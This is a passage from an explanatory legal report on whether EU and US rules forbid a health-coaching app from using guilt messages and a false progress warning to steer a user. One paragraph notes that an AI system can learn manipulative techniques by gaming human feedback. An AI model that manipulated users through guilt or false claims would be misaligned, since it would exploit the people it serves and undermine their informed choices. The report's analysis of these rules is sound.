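| EU ban on manipulative AI | Almost certainly not | Serious harm that the company could have foreseen |
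| EU ban on exploiting vulnerability | Not in Ruth's case | Serious harm to someone whose age, disability or poverty the app exploits |
| EU consumer law | Probably not | Using guilt to stop her from cancelling |
| US rules for wellness products | No | A claim that the app treats a disease, though the rules still wouldn't ban guilt |
| US ban on unfair or deceptive practices | Probably not | A false claim or a substantial injury |
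| California and New York chatbot laws | No | Neither law bans guilt as such |

### The EU rules

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans two relevant practices, and both bans have applied since February 2025. The European Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act this August (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). Amendments in June kept its main provisions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The latest addition, a ban on AI "nudification" apps, took effect on 2 December and doesn't concern health coaches (EUbusiness, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps comes into force*, 2026).

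The first ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, it applies only if the technique also substantially impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

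The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* are not binding, but they explain how the Commission reads the law. They include two examples close to Ruth's app. In one, a well-being chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise excessively without rest or water. The ban applies if some users can reasonably be expected to follow the advice and suffer serious harm, such as a heart attack. In the other, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The ban does not apply, because any discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it.

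The smoking example shows how much manipulation the law allows when the goal is healthy. The Commission doesn't discuss whether the users had asked for help, or what should happen if they told the chatbot to stop. A guilt message that gets Ruth to take a ten-minute walk does even less harm, so it is very unlikely to meet the threshold, even if a regulator considers the technique manipulative.

The ban could still apply to an app that learned to manipulate people by itself. The Commission says it covers systems that pick up manipulative techniques from their training data or by gaming human feedback, whatever their makers intended. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also concludes that intent isn't necessary. For legal purposes, this largely settles the philosophers' question about whether a learning system can manipulate. However, the Commission excludes incidental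 manipulation if the company has taken appropriate precautions, so a company that measures pressure and acts on the results would be in a stronger position than one that doesn't measure it.

Regulators normally ask how a technique would affect an average member of the targeted group. The Commission accepts that this test can fail when manipulation is personalized, and allows regulators to examine the effect on particular individuals instead. Separate results for the least responsive tenth of users would be useful evidence in such a case.

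The second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the first, it requires that the system materially distort behaviour and that the harm be significant, but it does not require an impaired ability to make an informed decision. Being tired, lonely or upset after a phone call is not enough for this ban, though exploiting such a state could fall under the first. Elisa, the calorie-counter user with exercise bulimia, has a stronger case than Ruth because her condition might count as a disability, and an app that used guilt to make her exercise more could seriously harm her health.

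EU consumer law bans misleading and aggressive commercial practices that are likely to change a consumer's decision about a transaction, with no threshold of significant harm. The Commission notes that even accurate information can mislead, depending on how it is presented. Because keeping a subscription is a transaction and taking a walk isn't, telling a user "You'll be letting yourself down" is riskier for the company when the user is trying to cancel than when the assistant is suggesting a walk.

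### The US rules

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices. Under federal law, software is not a medical device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease, so Ruth's app is excluded. If the company advertised the app as a treatment for high blood pressure, the agency could regulate it as a device and ask whether it was safe and effective, but the agency has no specific rule against making users feel guilty.

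The Federal Trade Commission enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. Under the agency's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, emotional harm alone is not ordinarily enough. Ruth can also turn the prompts off, so the guilt message probably isn't unfair under this test. The false warning that she will lose her week's progress is more likely to be illegal, because a claim can be deceptive without causing substantial injury. The agency would still have to show that the warning was likely to affect her decisions about the product, such as whether to keep paying for it.

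California and New York have laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a relationship with the user or meet social needs. A health coaching app with a name, a memory and a friendly manner might qualify, but an app that only sends prompts would not. As enacted, both laws require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to tell users, at least in some circumstances, that the chatbot isn't human. California adds protections for minors, including reminders to take a break. An earlier draft of its law would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people engaged, but legislators removed that provision.

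Neither law stops a coach from making an adult feel guilty about a missed walk. But state rules are changing quickly, and some bills introduced in 2026 target techniques that keep minors talking to a chatbot. A company whose coach has teenage users would need to check the law in each state.
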